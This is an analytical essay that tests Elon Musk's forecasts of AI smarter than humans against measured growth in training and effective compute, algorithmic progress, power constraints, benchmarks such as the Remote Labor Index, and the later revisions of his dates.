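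Musk also attached odds to the forecast at least once. According to Raydata's summary of the Abundance Summit talk, the end of 2025 was his 50th percentile, meaning he thought AI smarter than any one person was as likely to arrive before then as after. If the summary is accurate, missing the date by a year would not be a serious error.

Musk had a commercial interest in such forecasts. The Irish Times reported that he was trying to raise billions of dollars for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, pointed out that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially those about products he is selling. That is a good reason to check his argument, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

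### From compute to human-level AI

Musk discussed compute and the forecasts together in both interviews. At the summit, the compute remark came about a minute after the forecast, and Raydata describes the growth of compute as what drives it. DailyAI wrote that he expected growing compute, together with "almost daily software breakthroughs", to produce AI smarter than any one human. In both cases the linking words belong to the writer rather than to Musk, so it isn't certain that he derived the date from the growth rate. The argument would go roughly like this:

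1. The compute available for AI is growing about a hundredfold a year.
2. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
3. So AI will be smarter than any one human within about two years.

Musk's growth rate is too high. Over the 21 months from April 2024 to the end of 2025, it would multiply compute by about 3,000 (100^(21/12)), and his softer figure of tenfold a year would multiply it by 56. Training compute, which matters most for a single model's capability, has grown 4–5x per year, or 11–17x over 21 months. If his forecast needed a 3,000-fold increase, training compute growing at that rate would fall short by a factor of roughly 200 or more.

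The second step is broadly right. More compute lets developers train larger models on more data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that this improves performance across various tasks. But the connection is loose. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better training data was the most likely explanation. This weakens Musk's argument, but it also means slow growth in compute can't refute his forecast, because AI could have become smarter than humans in other ways.

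### Better algorithms count too

Musk mentioned software as well as chips, and a fair test of his forecast has to include both. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency

The gain in efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms and data cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets the same test score with a third of the operations, a developer with the same chips has three times as much effective compute.

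In the month of Musk's X post, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7x per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Several newer figures are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6x. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance falls 3.2x per year, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

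If algorithms improved about 3x per year and training compute grew 4–5x, effective compute would grow 12–15x per year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5x for better hardware, 2.5x for higher investment and 3x for better algorithms to get 11.25x, which it rounds down to 10x. Both estimates are far below the 100x per year implied by Musk's claim.

Some recent estimates of software progress are much higher, though. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10x per year, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. Combined with growth in training compute, that would make effective compute grow 40–50x per year, or anywhere from 8x to 250x across his range. He warned that the evidence was "pretty shoddy" and that his guess might change from day to day.

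| Measure | Growth per year | Growth from April 2024 to end of 2025 | When growth reaches 3,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at Musk's rate | 100x | 3,000x | End of 2025 |
| Compute at Musk's softer rate | 10x | 56x | Late 2027 |
| Training compute, as measured | 4–5x | 11–17x | 2029 or early 2030 |
| Effective compute, algorithms at 3x | 12–15x | 77–114x | Mid-2027 |
| Effective compute, algorithms at 10x | 40–50x | 640–940x | Mid-2026 |

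So if Ho is right, effective compute grew nearly as much as Musk's rate implied, and his date would have been off by only about half a year. But this comparison favors Musk, because it includes software progress in the measured growth and not in his rate, even though he expected software breakthroughs on top of the growth in compute. With algorithms improving 10x per year, his rate would make effective compute grow 1,000x per year.

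*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives an even higher estimate. It found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how one averages the results. This measures how little compute later developers need to match a level that somebody else has already reached. They can often do so by training on the output of a stronger model, so the figure may overstate how fast algorithms improve the best models.

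Algorithms and compute are also difficult to treat as separate factors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that modern language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. Ho reports that it needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM in training runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Some of what looks like steady progress in software may therefore come from using more compute, and would have slowed if growth in compute had. However, these experiments were tiny by modern standards, and the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

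### Why no compute figure gives a date

Even a perfect estimate of effective compute would leave the third step of the argument unsupported, because nobody knows how much is enough. Let R be the number of times more effective compute that human-level AI needs than today's best model used, and g the yearly growth factor. Then:

years until human-level AI = ln R / ln g

If R is 1,000, compute grows by that factor in 1.5 years at Musk's rate of 100x per year, and in 2.7 years at 13x per year. If R is a million, the same rates take 3 years and 5.4 years. A forecast of human-level AI within 21 months, at Musk's rate, in effect requires R to have been no more than about 3,000. The press reports of his interviews give no reason to think it was that low.

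Forecasters who start from compute have to estimate this requirement separately. An Epoch AI model of when developers might train transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy) has four inputs: investment, the price of hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute required. It produces a probability for each year rather than a single date. R may also not be a fixed number, since some abilities might depend more on a new method or new data than on scale.

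### The shortages Musk predicted

Musk's forecasts of shortages fit badly with tenfold growth every six months. In Berlin he predicted a shortage of voltage transformers, which step grid power down to a level chips can use, followed by a shortage of electricity in 2025. He later told Tangen much the same, but put the electricity shortage "in a year or two".

A power shortage in 2025 would have slowed the growth of compute in the year Musk expected AI to be smarter than any one human. However, The Irish Times presented the forecast as conditional on the supply of electricity and hardware, and DailyAI reported that Musk was confident the industry would overcome these constraints.

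If OpenAI's compute had grown at Musk's rate from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, it would have increased 10,000-fold. The company had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the start of that period, and by the end each unit of power delivered roughly 1.8 times as much compute. OpenAI alone would therefore have needed about 1,100 gigawatts, more than twice the 500 gigawatts that Musk gives as average power use in the United States.

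The shortages that occurred were not severe enough to stop the build-out. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024, when electrical transformers were supposed to be the bottleneck, and again in 2025, when the world's AI compute also roughly tripled. Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were probably not running yet. Epoch AI estimated how many from normal installation times, not from a lack of power, though some sites may still have been waiting for electricity.

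Musk has since given a later date for when power will limit AI. At Davos in January 2026, he said that "very soon, maybe even later this year" the industry would be making more chips than it could turn on, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, also in 2026, he argued that chip output was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was nearly flat. He may well be right that power will limit AI, but his 2025 date was too early.

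### Did AI overtake any one human by the end of 2025?

The growth of compute almost certainly does not support Musk's forecasts. In October 2025, two months before his deadline, Mazeika and colleagues published *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of the projects.

An AI that fails at 39 out of 40 paid jobs is unlikely to be smarter than any individual human, even if no single freelancer could complete every project in the index either. Musk doesn't seem to have thought AI had reached that level either. In September 2025 he said that AI smarter than a single human in every respect might appear "as early as next year", according to a summary by the financial news service Wallstreetcn (2025).

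Progress since then has been very fast. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% on the same index. AI has also solved long-unsolved mathematical problems. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

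The same generation of models still struggles with more ordinary work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

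Musk's forecast was about a year early if AI counts as smarter than any human once it proves theorems that no human could. If it has to match a competent employee at everyday research, that hasn't happened yet. Either way, AI reached its current abilities without compute growing at anything like 100x per year, so his forecast depended less on his growth rate than he made it sound.

### The 2029 forecast and Musk's later dates

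Musk's forecast that AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029 is still open. His own dates for both forecasts have slipped:

| Date and occasion | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, post on X | 2025 | 2029 |
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | End of 2025, at even odds | 2029–2030 |
| April 2024, Tangen interview | Around the end of 2025 | Within five years |
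| October 2024, Riyadh | Possibly within a year or two | About three years after that |
| September 2025, All-In podcast | As early as 2026 | |
| January 2026, Davos | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026, The Economist | | About 2031 |

The first date slipped by one to two years in less than two years, so it barely got any closer. The second has slipped by about two years since 2024. In the latest interview, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he put it "around five years" away, the same distance as in April 2024. He has not become more cautious about the present, however. Wallstreetcn (2026) reported him saying at the Abundance Summit in March 2026 that AI had begun to improve itself and that the process might be fully automated the following year.

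The forecast about all humans combined may depend more on compute than the one about a single human, because it concerns a worldwide total. Musk told Tangen that "the total amount of sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years. If one person's intelligence corresponds to a fixed amount of compute, going from one person to eight billion would take just under five years at 100x per year, close to the gap between his two original dates. It would take 21 years at the recent growth rate of installed compute, about 3x per year.

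This is a crude calculation, and Musk may never have made it. Developers can run many copies of a finished model at once, so the total would start far above the intelligence of one person. It is also unclear whether a billion copies of one mind would be a billion times as intelligent in any useful sense.

His more recent growth figures are lower and describe improvement in AI rather than growth in compute alone. In Riyadh in October 2024 he said that AI was getting "10 times better per year", as New Atlas reported. Fortune (2026) quoted him in January 2026 as expecting "a 10x improvement per year type thing" for the foreseeable future, which he based on smarter use of each gigabyte, better computers and bigger budgets. Effective compute combines much the same factors, and his figure matches the estimate in *From AGI to ASI*. It is a tenth of the yearly growth he claimed for compute alone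 in 2024.
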